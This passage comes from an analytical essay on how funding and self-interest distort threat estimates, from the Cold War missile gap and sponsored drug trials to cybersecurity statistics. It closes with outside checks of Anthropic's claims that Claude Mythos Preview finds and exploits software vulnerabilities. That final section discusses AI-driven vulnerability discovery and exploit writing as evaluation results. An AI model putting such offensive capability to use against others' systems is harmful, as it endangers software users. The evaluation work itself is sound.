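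The finding had little effect on the forecasts. In a 1960 estimate, which the State Department has also published, the agencies acknowledged that an "exhaustive re-examination" had identified no operational site beyond the test range. They still believed mass production was under way, because of the time since the first tests, their success and the faster rate of firing. In August 1960 the CIA forecast 400 ICBMs for mid-1963, the middle of the range it had accepted in February. The Air Force raised its forecast from 640 to 700. The Army and Navy chose 200, and the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the document.

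### The election and the satellite pictures

John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his presidential campaign. In October 1960 he said on television that the Soviets were "going to be ahead of us" in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows from a declassified letter that Dulles had briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July, although people often say that Kennedy had not seen the intelligence.

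Even after the briefing, Kennedy could have used the CIA's figures and still found a gap. The joint forecast of that February projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, while an earlier American schedule called for only 65 Atlas missiles in 1961. When Kennedy asked how America's missile programme stood, Dulles told him to ask the Defense Department.

In August 1960 a satellite from Corona, the first American photographic spy satellite programme, returned more usable film of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the next year later Corona satellites photographed suspected launch sites, and analysts found that many were not missile sites or were still in the early stages of construction. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing.

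The agencies were still slow to revise their estimate. In June 1961 they jointly estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. On 21 September, when the United States had 63 ICBMs, they cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, according to David (2016) in *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief*.

Even then the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, putting the mid-1961 number at about 50, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). One of his reasons was that the Soviets' aggressive foreign policy "indicates a substantial ICBM capability". Inferring weapons from hostile behaviour is close to the circular reasoning on Kaufmann's list of signs.

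### Why the error lasted

High estimates of the Soviet missile force helped the Air Force's budget in two ways. More Soviet missiles meant more targets for American bombers and missiles, and a greater need for spares to replace those lost in an attack. Kaplan describes intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command who briefed audiences on ICBMs hidden in barns and medieval monasteries. No search could have proved them wrong, because they could always say the missiles were hidden somewhere else.

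Outside experts repeated the Air Force's figures without knowing it. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its annual estimates to contractors, including RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. This left RAND's strategists with figures only from the Air Force or Strategic Air Command. They thought it was cautious to test their conclusions against a Soviet force of 150 or 250 missiles, because they did not know that some agencies expected only 50. In January 1959 one of them, Albert Wohlstetter, published an influential article arguing that America could not count on being able to retaliate. Some readers may have taken the article as independent support for the alarm, but it was partly based on the Air Force's forecast.

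Politicians also had reasons to prefer the highest estimate. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Secretary of the Air Force who wanted to be president, adopted Lanphier's claims and presented them to Eisenhower in August 1958. Most Democrats in the Senate heard only the Air Force's figures. Eisenhower had better information, but he could not cite it publicly without revealing the U-2, which was secret even from Congress.

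Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and that June the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper. When his son asked at the time why he was exaggerating, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether "Americans believed in our power". The historian John Prados told the JFK Library panel that the Soviets could see how well the bluff was working, because William Whalen, an American officer with access to the US estimates, was selling them information.

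Readers also confused what the Soviets could build with what they would build, comparing the theoretical limit of Soviet production with the number of missiles America had actually planned. In January 1960 the new Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that earlier figures had "dealt with theoretical Soviet capability" and that the new ones described what the Soviets would probably do. The new method was clearly better, but it came in an election year from an administration that critics accused of neglecting defence. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why officials had changed the basis of the estimates. Dulles replied that the lower numbers also reflected new evidence. The change of method fixed only part of the problem, because the "probable" forecast for mid-1960 was still about nine times too high.

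### Honest uncertainty or motive

Parkinson and Potter mostly treat the missile gap as an honest mistake. The Soviets kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts reasonably expected them to deploy it widely. But the missile was bulky and could not stay fueled for long, and the Soviets had decided to build only a few. Naftali adds that, without firm evidence, no president could safely have told voters that a hostile power was bluffing. Kaplan puts more weight on the Air Force's interests. Bird and Bird call the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous", but also say that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit.

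The forecasts allow a rough division of the blame. In February 1960 the Air Force overestimated the mid-1963 Soviet force by 549 launchers, while the middle of the joint range was 309 too high. Agencies without the Air Force's budget interest therefore made an error more than half as large. This comparison understates the Air Force's share of the blame, since the other agencies had long relied on its data. But the Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money and would have gained from a small Soviet missile force, and their August 1960 forecast of 200 launchers was still more than double the true figure. Self-interest cannot easily explain that overestimate, but it better explains why the Air Force forecast the highest numbers and was the last to give them up.

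Suspicion of motives also led people to dismiss the most accurate forecasts, which came from the Army and Navy. Kaplan reports that few at the CIA or the Air Force took these figures seriously, partly because both services so obviously wanted a smaller Air Force. The Navy's head of intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. Kaplan's own accounts of the CIA analysts who disproved the gap show how easy it is to find a motive or miss one. At the JFK Library he said they had no vested interest, but in his book he describes them as eager to break into strategic forecasting, "where all the big action and excitement lay".

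### A rival team with its own slant

By 1976, critics were complaining that the CIA was now underestimating the Soviets. That year the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let outside panels, known as Team B, read the same secret material as its analysts and write competing assessments. The best-known panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet strategic aims. Its organisers chose members who already took a pessimistic view of those aims.

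The panel concluded that the Soviets wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. It expected them to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice as many as they actually had. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one in secret. Competing analysis can expose hidden assumptions. But this exercise pushed the estimates in only one direction, because nobody appointed a panel of people who thought the CIA was too alarmist.

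### Threats that analysts underestimated

The critics of 1976 were right that the United States had underestimated the Soviet buildup in the previous decade. In 1965 Robert McNamara, the Defense Secretary, said publicly that the Soviets had decided they had lost the race for numbers and were not trying to catch up. They had 896 ICBMs by late 1968, and by 1972 they had 1,618 launchers built or under construction, compared with America's 1,054. Satellites had made existing launchers easy to count, but McNamara could not learn from photographs what the Soviets would decide to build next. Wohlstetter later compared the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s with the results and found that the Soviets had usually built more than even the high forecasts predicted.

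American analysts made a similar mistake over Cuba. On 19 September 1962, the intelligence agencies issued an estimate that judged it unlikely that the Soviets would place nuclear missiles on the island. A U-2 photographed the missiles less than a month later. Sherman Kent, whose board had drafted the estimate, wrote in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) that the analysts had known the Soviets could send missiles but thought such a risk would be out of character. Judging adversaries by their probable behaviour rather than their theoretical capacity, as Gates preferred, reduces exaggeration, but it makes forecasters more likely to be wrong when a leader does something he has never done before.

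Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong, and American agencies thought that a bomb was probably years away. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work in undeclared buildings at the site the agency had been visiting. Iraq had also begun rushing to make a bomb from reactor fuel. Because they remembered this failure, some American analysts were too ready to believe that Iraq was hiding weapons in 2002.

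### How far the comparison with AI goes

A dangerous-capability finding, like the estimate of 1957, is usually a statement about what could happen. If a model breaks into a browser in a laboratory, we learn little about how many criminals will use it that way or how quickly defenders will fix the flaw. Treating such a finding as a forecast of what will happen repeats the mistake that Gates tried to correct. RAND's strategists were also sincere and capable but still passed on the Air Force's error, which is a good reason to ask where supposedly independent experts got their numbers.

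The Air Force, however, was guessing about another country's weapons. An AI company that announces a dangerous model is more like Khrushchev boasting about Soviet missiles, because it is describing something of its own. It can run more tests, so it has less excuse than the Air Force for a large exaggeration. An exaggeration would also be harder to hide. Outsiders couldn't visit Soviet launch sites to count the missiles, but they can test many AI models directly, and some have tested Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview.

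Direct testing works less well when a company withholds its strongest model or decides what testers may see, as Iraq did with weapons inspectors. It does not work for predictions about models nobody has built. Those predictions most resemble the missile forecasts of 1957, when analysts had seen four launches from Tyuratam and were estimating what the Soviets could have several years later.

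## What studies of sponsored research found, from drug trials to security firms

The missile gap was a single episode, and historians still disagree about how much of the error to blame on the Air Force's budget. The influence of funding is easier to measure in medicine, where companies pay for many drug trials and governments, charities and universities pay for many others. Researchers who compared large numbers of both found a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do.

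### The funding effect in drug trials

The standard estimate comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), published by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored drug or device studies with studies funded in other ways. For each feature, the table shows how common it was in sponsored studies as a multiple of how common it was in the others.

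| Feature of the study | Ratio, sponsored to other | 95% interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

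If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a drug, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies did. An earlier review, *Pharmaceutical industry sponsorship and research outcome and quality* (2003), reported an odds ratio of 4.05. This can't be compared directly with 1.27, because an odds ratio is larger than a simple ratio when the outcome is common. Starting from the same 60, it implies about 86 favourable sponsored studies in every 100.

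The evidence is much weaker on harms than on benefits. Only four papers compared how sponsored and other studies reported harms, and the confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report favourable results on harms less often than other studies, or almost three times as often. Medicine therefore has fairly good evidence that sponsors overstate how well their products work, but this review doesn't show how far they understate the dangers.

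Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored trials were done badly. Sponsored trials did about as well as the others on the usual checks, which are whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments in advance, kept track of every patient and reported the outcomes they had measured. They did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. Similarly, none of the 13 studies of methods in the 2003 review rated industry's work as poorer.

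These checks missed the cause of the gap because they measure how well a trial answers its question, and a sponsor can choose a question whose answer will favour its drug. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. A company can get this result even from a perfectly blinded trial by giving patients too low a dose of the rival drug.

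The gap might still have an innocent explanation. Companies rarely pay for a large trial of a drug they expect to fail, so they may be testing better drugs. Suppose an honest study gives favourable results for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, and half the drugs in independent studies work. Half of the independent studies will then be favourable, and if sponsored studies are 1.27 times as likely to be favourable, 63.5% of them will be. Companies could reach that figure honestly if 72.5% of their drugs worked, but they could also reach it if only half worked and their studies gave favourable results for 47% of those that didn't.

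A favourable sponsored study has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the honest case, the same as an independent study, but only about 1.7 in the biased case. Better drugs can't explain the antipsychotic trials, because three drugs cannot each be better than the next in a circle. Better drugs also can't explain why sponsored studies' conclusions agreed less often with their own results.

Hansen, Lundh and colleagues, in *The Influence of Industry Funding and Other Financial Conflicts of Interest*, found a similar mismatch in systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies. Among 983 reviews of drug studies and 15 of device studies, those by people with financial conflicts of interest had similar numerical results to the rest but reached favourable conclusions 1.96 times as often. A reader who relied on the numerical results rather than the conclusions would have avoided much of the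 bias.

### How sponsors get the answers they want

There is unusually good evidence of how tobacco and sugar companies influenced the research they sponsored, because historians and health researchers have read thousands of internal company documents. Few of the companies' methods involved inventing data.

Sponsors can influence research by choosing which questions to fund. Tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer, and Coca-Cola has funded research on inactivity as a cause of obesity. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that both are real causes, so the research could be sound and still draw attention away from the product. The sugar industry did something similar with tooth decay. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015) found that its trade groups had paid for work on a decay vaccine and on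 enzymes to break up plaque, both of which would have let people go on eating sugar. A US government institute's 1971 request for research proposals on preventing decay incorporated 78% of a report the industry had submitted.

**Choosing the comparison.** Enstrom and Kabat (2003) used some tobacco industry money to finish a long study of Californians who had never smoked. They compared people married to smokers with people married to non-smokers, and found no significant difference in deaths from lung cancer or heart disease. The American Cancer Society, which had collected the original data, objected that smoke was so common in 1959 that both groups had breathed a lot of it. The Corn Refiners Association paid for a trial in which Lowndes and colleagues (2012) put overweight people on low-calorie diets containing either table sugar or high-fructose corn syrup. People lost similar amounts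 of weight on both. The trial was a fair test of one sugar against the other, but it couldn't show what happens when people drink sweetened soda on top of their normal meals.

**Choosing what to measure.** In 2002 Philip Morris scientists published four papers reporting that 333 cigarette additives did not make smoke more toxic. Using internal documents, Wertz and colleagues (2011) found in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives* that the company had changed its method of analysis after seeing unwelcome results. The additives increased the amount of particles in the smoke, so reporting toxins per milligram of particles hid the rise in toxins. When Wertz and colleagues calculated the figures per cigarette, 15 toxins had risen by at least a fifth.

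The best-known sugar case also depended on what the researchers measured. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016) discovered that a sugar trade group had paid Harvard scientists $6,500 for a review of diet and heart disease, published in 1967 without disclosing the payment. The review treated blood cholesterol as the measure that mattered and gave little weight to evidence that sugar raised other blood fats. By that measure, dietary fat looked much worse than sugar. The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) replied that these scientists had blamed fat before they received any sugar money and had also taken money from other food industries. If so, the trade group paid scientists who already agreed with it rather than changing their minds.

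**Choosing what to publish.** In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a psychologist at Philip Morris, showed that rats would press a lever for nicotine, which suggested it was addictive. The company had him withdraw a paper a journal had accepted, and then closed his laboratory. Around 1970 the sugar industry ended a rat study at the University of Birmingham after early results suggested a possible link between sugar and bladder cancer. Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017) found no published results from it.

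Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 written by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Industry ties predicted a review's conclusion, while its quality did not. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues (2013) found the same pattern in reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Reviewers with food-industry conflicts of interest found the evidence too weak to show a link in five of six conclusions, while those without such conflicts found a link in ten of twelve.

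A company could use all of these methods to make its AI model look dangerous, for instance by comparing the model's users with people who had no internet access, or by counting partial steps towards a weapon as success. It could just as easily do the reverse to make the model look safe.

### Fields where danger sells

Tobacco and sugar companies profited when the public felt safe, so critics who cite them to argue that AI companies exaggerate danger are citing the opposite incentive. If AI companies behaved like tobacco companies, they would hide what their models can do. Computer security is a closer comparison for threat inflation, because security firms earn more when customers are worried.

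Security firms sell protection and detailed threat reports, and publish some reports for free. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay describe the free reports mainly as marketing, and quote a Kaspersky researcher who called their purpose a "PR-coup". A firm can't easily prove that its product works, so it demonstrates its skill by analyzing a spectacular attack on an important victim.

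Earlier scholars had concluded that security firms' reports inflate threats, so Maschmeyer and colleagues asked instead which threats the firms left out. They collected 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from security firms and 71 from independent research centres. They expected the firms to neglect attacks on activists, journalists and charities, who can rarely afford expensive protection. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13%) discussed such attacks, and 22 made them the main subject. Just eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware, although independent researchers had found signs of it in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018.

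The firms also concentrated on America's rivals. When commercial reports blamed a state for attacks on activists and similar groups, they named China, Russia or Iran 35 times out of 40. The independent reports covered campaigns by those three countries but also traced attacks to Mexico, Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and others that the commercial reports had missed.

The 13% figure is hard to interpret by itself because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit such groups. A better comparison is possible for APT28, a hacking group that American prosecutors have linked to Russian military intelligence. One security firm found that activists, journalists and similar people made up 36% of the targets in one of the group's campaigns, and independent researchers found a share of 21% in another. Yet only 15 of 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned such targets, and only two gave them priority. Ronald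 Deibert, who co-wrote the study, has an interest in the result because he directs Citizen Lab, a leading independent source in the comparison. He and his co-authors acknowledge that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society.

Dangers therefore get too little attention when the people exposed to them cannot pay. A security firm has good reason to warn banks about AI-assisted break-ins, but much less reason to study how a government might use the same tools against a dissident. Applying a single discount to everything an interested party publishes is risky because the party may exaggerate one threat and, by not mentioning another, wrongly suggest that it is minor.

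### How one survey answer can become a billion dollars

Survey estimates of the money lost to cybercrime can be too high even if nobody running the survey intends it. Most people lose nothing and a few lose a great deal, and surveys usually rely on whatever people say they lost. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) found that one or two answers sometimes accounted for most of a national estimate.

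SiliconANGLE's *Good News on Security* (2012) repeated their example of a survey of 5,000 people whose result is applied to a population of 200 million. Every dollar reported in the survey adds $40,000 to the estimate, so one person who wrongly reports losing $25,000 adds $1 billion. Nobody can report a negative loss, so no answer can offset an exaggerated one, whereas mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in a political poll.

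Survey estimates of losses can be far off even when everyone answers honestly. Suppose one person in 10,000 has lost $100,000 and everyone else has lost nothing, so the true total for 200 million people is $2 billion. A survey of 5,000 people has about a 61% chance of finding no victims, which gives an estimate of zero. It has about a 30% chance of finding one victim, which gives an estimate of $4 billion. No survey of this size can produce the right total. Without altering any responses, a firm could run several surveys and publish the most newsworthy result to exaggerate the problem, or publish a zero to reassure its customers.

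Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which might sell more if customers thought computers were safe. But anyone can check the researchers' arithmetic, so their employer hardly matters to this part of the argument.

### The claim that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, two researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two employees of the company Safe Security published a working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). They wrote that AI drove 80% of attacks in 2023 and 2024 that used ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. They based this on linking 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to groups that used AI.

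They labelled certain criminal groups as AI users and counted every attack by those groups, without examining the individual attacks for signs of AI. If a member of a group had once used a chatbot to write an email, all the group's attacks that year would count as AI attacks.

The denominator, 2,811, is the total for only the ten leading groups that the authors associated with AI, not for all recorded attacks as claimed. A table about halfway through the paper lists those groups' attacks, and its 2024 column adds up to exactly 2,811. Eight of the ten groups account for the 2,272 attacks.

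| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted as AI-driven? | Source cited beside the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes | US government advisory |
| Play | 340 | No | None |
| Akira | 314 | Yes | Web article on attacks expected in 2025 |
| Medusa | 199 | No | None |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes | US government advisory |
| ALPHV (BlackCat) | 155 | Yes | US government advisory |
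| Cactus | 93 | Yes | Security firm's account of one infection |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes | Security firm's account of one attack |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes | Security firm's report on AI use |

The 80.83% figure is the share of ten groups' attacks that came from eight of them. It would have been 100% if the paper had counted all ten groups it called "AI-associated", and lower if the total had included every other ransomware group. The paper also assigns the 2,811 attacks to 2023 and 2024, but its table has 5,562 for those two years.

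The evidence that the eight groups used AI was also thin. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, reported that none of the government advisories cited for four of the groups mention AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three-quarters. The source for Akira was an article whose headline warned about the following year. The paper also lists WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks, as AI-powered attacks. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the work "absolutely ridiculous".

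The authors had several reasons to want an alarming answer. According to Gooding, Safe Security sells an AI-driven system for measuring cyber risk, and the paper ends by urging organisations to embrace AI in managing that risk. It cites a post from the company's blog in support. The paper's title page lists only MIT posts for the lead author, Michael Siegel, but Safe Security's *Technical Advisory Board* lists him as a member. In its online profile *Michael Coden*, the consultancy The Decision Lab says that Coden, the associate director of Siegel's research group, also advises the company.

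According to Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Join Us* page, the group gets most of its money from corporate members, who pay $45,000 a year, or $120,000 for a closer role. The page does not name Safe Security as a member, and there is no public evidence that the company paid for the paper. The known links are the shared authorship and the advisory posts. Gooding, too, writes for a security firm, Socket, but her main charge is easy to check against the advisories.

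MIT's name helped the 80% figure spread. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) announced that researchers "were able to determine" it, as if it were an established fact. That September, Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, told readers of a security news site that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Critics rebutted it in detail in late October, about six months after the paper was published, and MIT removed the paper within days. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* says that MIT promised a revised version. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* described the removal as a forced withdrawal.

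Better evidence from 2026 makes the MIT paper's claim that AI-run attacks were the norm look even less plausible. In August, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl judged in *Beyond the Hype*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, that AI was not yet fundamentally reinventing cybercrime. That month, THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* reported research finding that AI made attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the old methods. In November, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an attack in which a human and an AI agent shared the work, and called it the first such case that the security company Bitdefender had investigated. Bitdefender sells protection and so had little reason to play down earlier cases, yet it reported this first one a year and a half after the MIT paper made its claim.

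The Bitdefender case also shows why a discredited statistic is poor evidence that a danger is imaginary. Criminals did begin to run ransomware attacks partly with AI agents, as the paper had warned, though it had no good evidence that they were already doing so on a large scale. In October 2026 a CBS News headline read *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. "Linked" could mean that an AI agent ran the attack or that someone used a chatbot to polish the ransom note, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as a link.

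### Bias without a paying company

Many of the non-profits that study AI danger sell nothing, but researchers' beliefs can also distort their work. Psychotherapy researchers call a prior commitment to one theory or treatment "researcher allegiance", and they have measured it. For example, someone who has spent a career developing cognitive therapy may run the trial that compares it with a rival treatment.

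Luborsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, studied 29 comparisons of treatments. They judged each researcher's allegiance from published writings, colleagues' opinions and the researcher's own account. The combined score correlated with the results at 0.85, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allegiance could therefore statistically account for more than two-thirds of the variation in the results.

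Later work found a much weaker relationship. Munder and colleagues (2013) combined 30 earlier analyses and found an average correlation of about 0.26, which accounts for roughly 7% of the variation. The correlation was larger in analyses by people who believed that allegiance causes bias, which suggests that researchers who study allegiance have allegiances of their own.

A correlation of either size has two possible causes. Researchers may favour their preferred therapy when they design the trial, train the therapists and interpret the results. Or they may prefer it because earlier trials showed that it worked, in which case their allegiance is a sensible response to evidence. Both explanations are also possible in AI research. Someone who joins an AI safety organisation after seeing worrying test results will look biased to anyone who considers only that the job came before the publication.

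Cope and Allison (2010) coined the term "white hat bias" for distorting research to serve ends that people consider righteous. They looked at how scientists had cited two trials that tried to get young people to consume fewer sugary drinks. Neither trial had found a clear effect on average weight across all participants, but more than two-thirds of the papers that cited them exaggerated the evidence that drinking less soda reduces weight. These scientists were not selling anything, and many presumably thought that soda was bad for children and that a stronger statement could do little harm.

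Allison has received money from food and drink companies, which would benefit if people distrusted research critical of soda, but readers can compare the citing papers with the original trials themselves. This check is especially useful for AI danger claims. Researchers may find in a careful test that a model helped with one step of a task under particular conditions. A charity may then cite the result in a briefing as proof that AI helps people build weapons, and a politician may cite the briefing. All of them may be sincere, but anyone who read only the last document would miss the exaggeration.

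Philanthropists can also influence a field just by choosing which researchers to fund. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which companies fund scientists whose views and methods already suit them and then leave them alone. Drug companies, for example, backed researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and the money helped those researchers become prominent. A foundation convinced that AI is dangerous could have the same effect by funding applicants who agree. The published work as a whole would then lean towards alarm, even if nobody had told any grantee what to find.

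A foundation that wants to reduce a risk has a legitimate reason to select researchers who take it seriously, and sceptics may not apply. If its grantees report no sceptical results, that is therefore weak evidence that no such results exist.

### Company money in technology and AI research

Two papers from 2025 deal with technology companies more directly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue from examples, most of them about Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They cite leaked documents and allegations by Meta employees that the company hid research on risks to children. Meta answered that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy.

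A company can set a stricter standard for evidence of harm than for evidence of benefit, as two studies of Facebook show. When Meta researchers reported that Facebook improved people's well-being, they used a lenient statistical threshold, accepting a one-in-ten chance of a false positive. In a later collaboration on the 2020 election, the team corrected for the large number of outcomes it was testing, which made it harder for each result to count as significant. People who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Trump, a result that would have passed the usual threshold without the correction but did not pass with it. Correcting for many tests is good practice, and there was more reason to do it in the second study. But a company can be careful in one study and relaxed in another, and each choice looks reasonable on its own.

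The paper's only new measurement concerns disclosure. Meta's research website named more than a thousand people who had received its grants or fellowships, but a search found just 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. The comparison suggests that many recipients did not disclose the funding, but it can't show how many, because a grant may lead to several papers or to work that never appears in a journal.

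*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) identified the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, mainly from the acknowledgements. The share with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums, because researchers do not always acknowledge their funders and some companies publish elsewhere.

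Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of publicly or non-profit-funded papers and 2% of those with no recorded funding. Industry-funded papers were also slightly more likely to cite one another and tended to cite more recent work. Large companies have more computing power and can hire well-known researchers, which could produce highly cited papers without any bias, so these patterns do not show that the findings were wrong or favoured the companies.

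Lundh and colleagues measured whether sponsored results favoured the sponsor, while Gnewuch and Ruas measured how much attention company-funded research received. Gnewuch and Ruas also put non-profit funders and governments in one group, which paid for 51% of the papers, so their categories would hide any effect of AI safety philanthropy. A study of how funding affects findings about AI danger would have to separate companies, governments and foundations, then compare how alarming the results they funded were on the same question.

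Such a study would also need to decide what counts as a result in the funder's favour. That is obvious for a drug company, but an AI company may want its model to look powerful to investors and harmless to regulators. If half of its researchers exaggerated the danger and the other half played it down, the average could show no funding effect even though every paper was biased.

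## Outside tests of the claims made for Claude Mythos Preview

By December 2026, a government institute, competing security firms, research groups and maintainers of widely used software had published checks of the claims Anthropic made for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April.

### What Anthropic said

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it, for example to take over the machine. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Its case rested on four claims, any of which could be true without the others:

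- Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, almost all without human guidance.
- It could turn such flaws into working exploits.
- It was a "leap" beyond earlier models.
- Once such skills spread, the damage to economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

Anthropic restricted access because of the last claim. It said it did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it wanted defenders to repair important software before other companies built similar models. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output,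 so they were also potential customers.

Outsiders could not check most of the flaws at first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 99% had not yet been repaired, so Anthropic withheld the details. For some flaws, Anthropic published cryptographic fingerprints of the files describing them and promised to release each file within 135 days of telling the software's owner. A fingerprint proves that Anthropic had a particular file in April, but not that the file describes a real flaw.

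### Finding flaws

AISLE, a competitor, questioned whether finding flaws needed such a powerful model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder Stanislav Fort isolated the code containing each of two flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens, recognised the 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one fully worked out the subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

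The main objection was that Fort had shown the models where to look. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a whole program, a file to start from and an instruction that amounted to "find a vulnerability", whereas Fort gave the small models the right function, often with a hint about what might be wrong with it. He acknowledged that their scores were therefore an upper limit on what they could do in a fully automatic search.

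A reader then noticed that one of the models still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort reran the test with seven models. They reported a vulnerability in all 20 runs on the flawed code, but also in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired code. Pooled across the models, such a report has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5, enough to raise belief that the code is flawed from 20% to 27%. GPT-OSS-120b was right in all six of its runs, but most of the others would have overwhelmed a maintainer with false reports.

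Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried the search without such help. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported that three leading commercial models and two open ones all missed both flaws unless testers gave them "extremely revealing hints".

AISLE replied by building a simple scanner that checks an entire codebase, so nobody has to choose which function to examine. AISLE's *System Over Model* reports that the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using models as small as those in the first test, but does not claim that it found the harder OpenBSD flaw. *System Over Model, Tested*, by an outside researcher, clearbluejar, describes running the scanner on about 50 files with two open models. Both seemed to miss the FreeBSD flaw at first but did better on a rerun. Vidoc Security, another security firm, also reported progress on several of the showcased flaws with public models.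 Cheap models could therefore find the FreeBSD flaw when used inside a well-designed search program, but there is much less evidence that they could have found the OpenBSD one.

AISLE has also overstated its own result. Its promotional article *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* says that most of the eight models "recovered the same analysis", although only one fully explained the OpenBSD flaw. Fort made a better case in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, where he counted three officially catalogued FreeBSD vulnerabilities each for AISLE and Anthropic in the same release cycle. But AISLE's commercial system has used many models, including Anthropic's, so the tie is evidence for the system, not for small models.

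The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with more than twenty billion copies in use, had less reason than a competitor to belittle the model. In May, someone with access to Mythos Preview scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code for its lead developer, who describes the results in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). The scan report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg's team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three others to be false positives and the last an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty further bugs, with hardly any mistakes.

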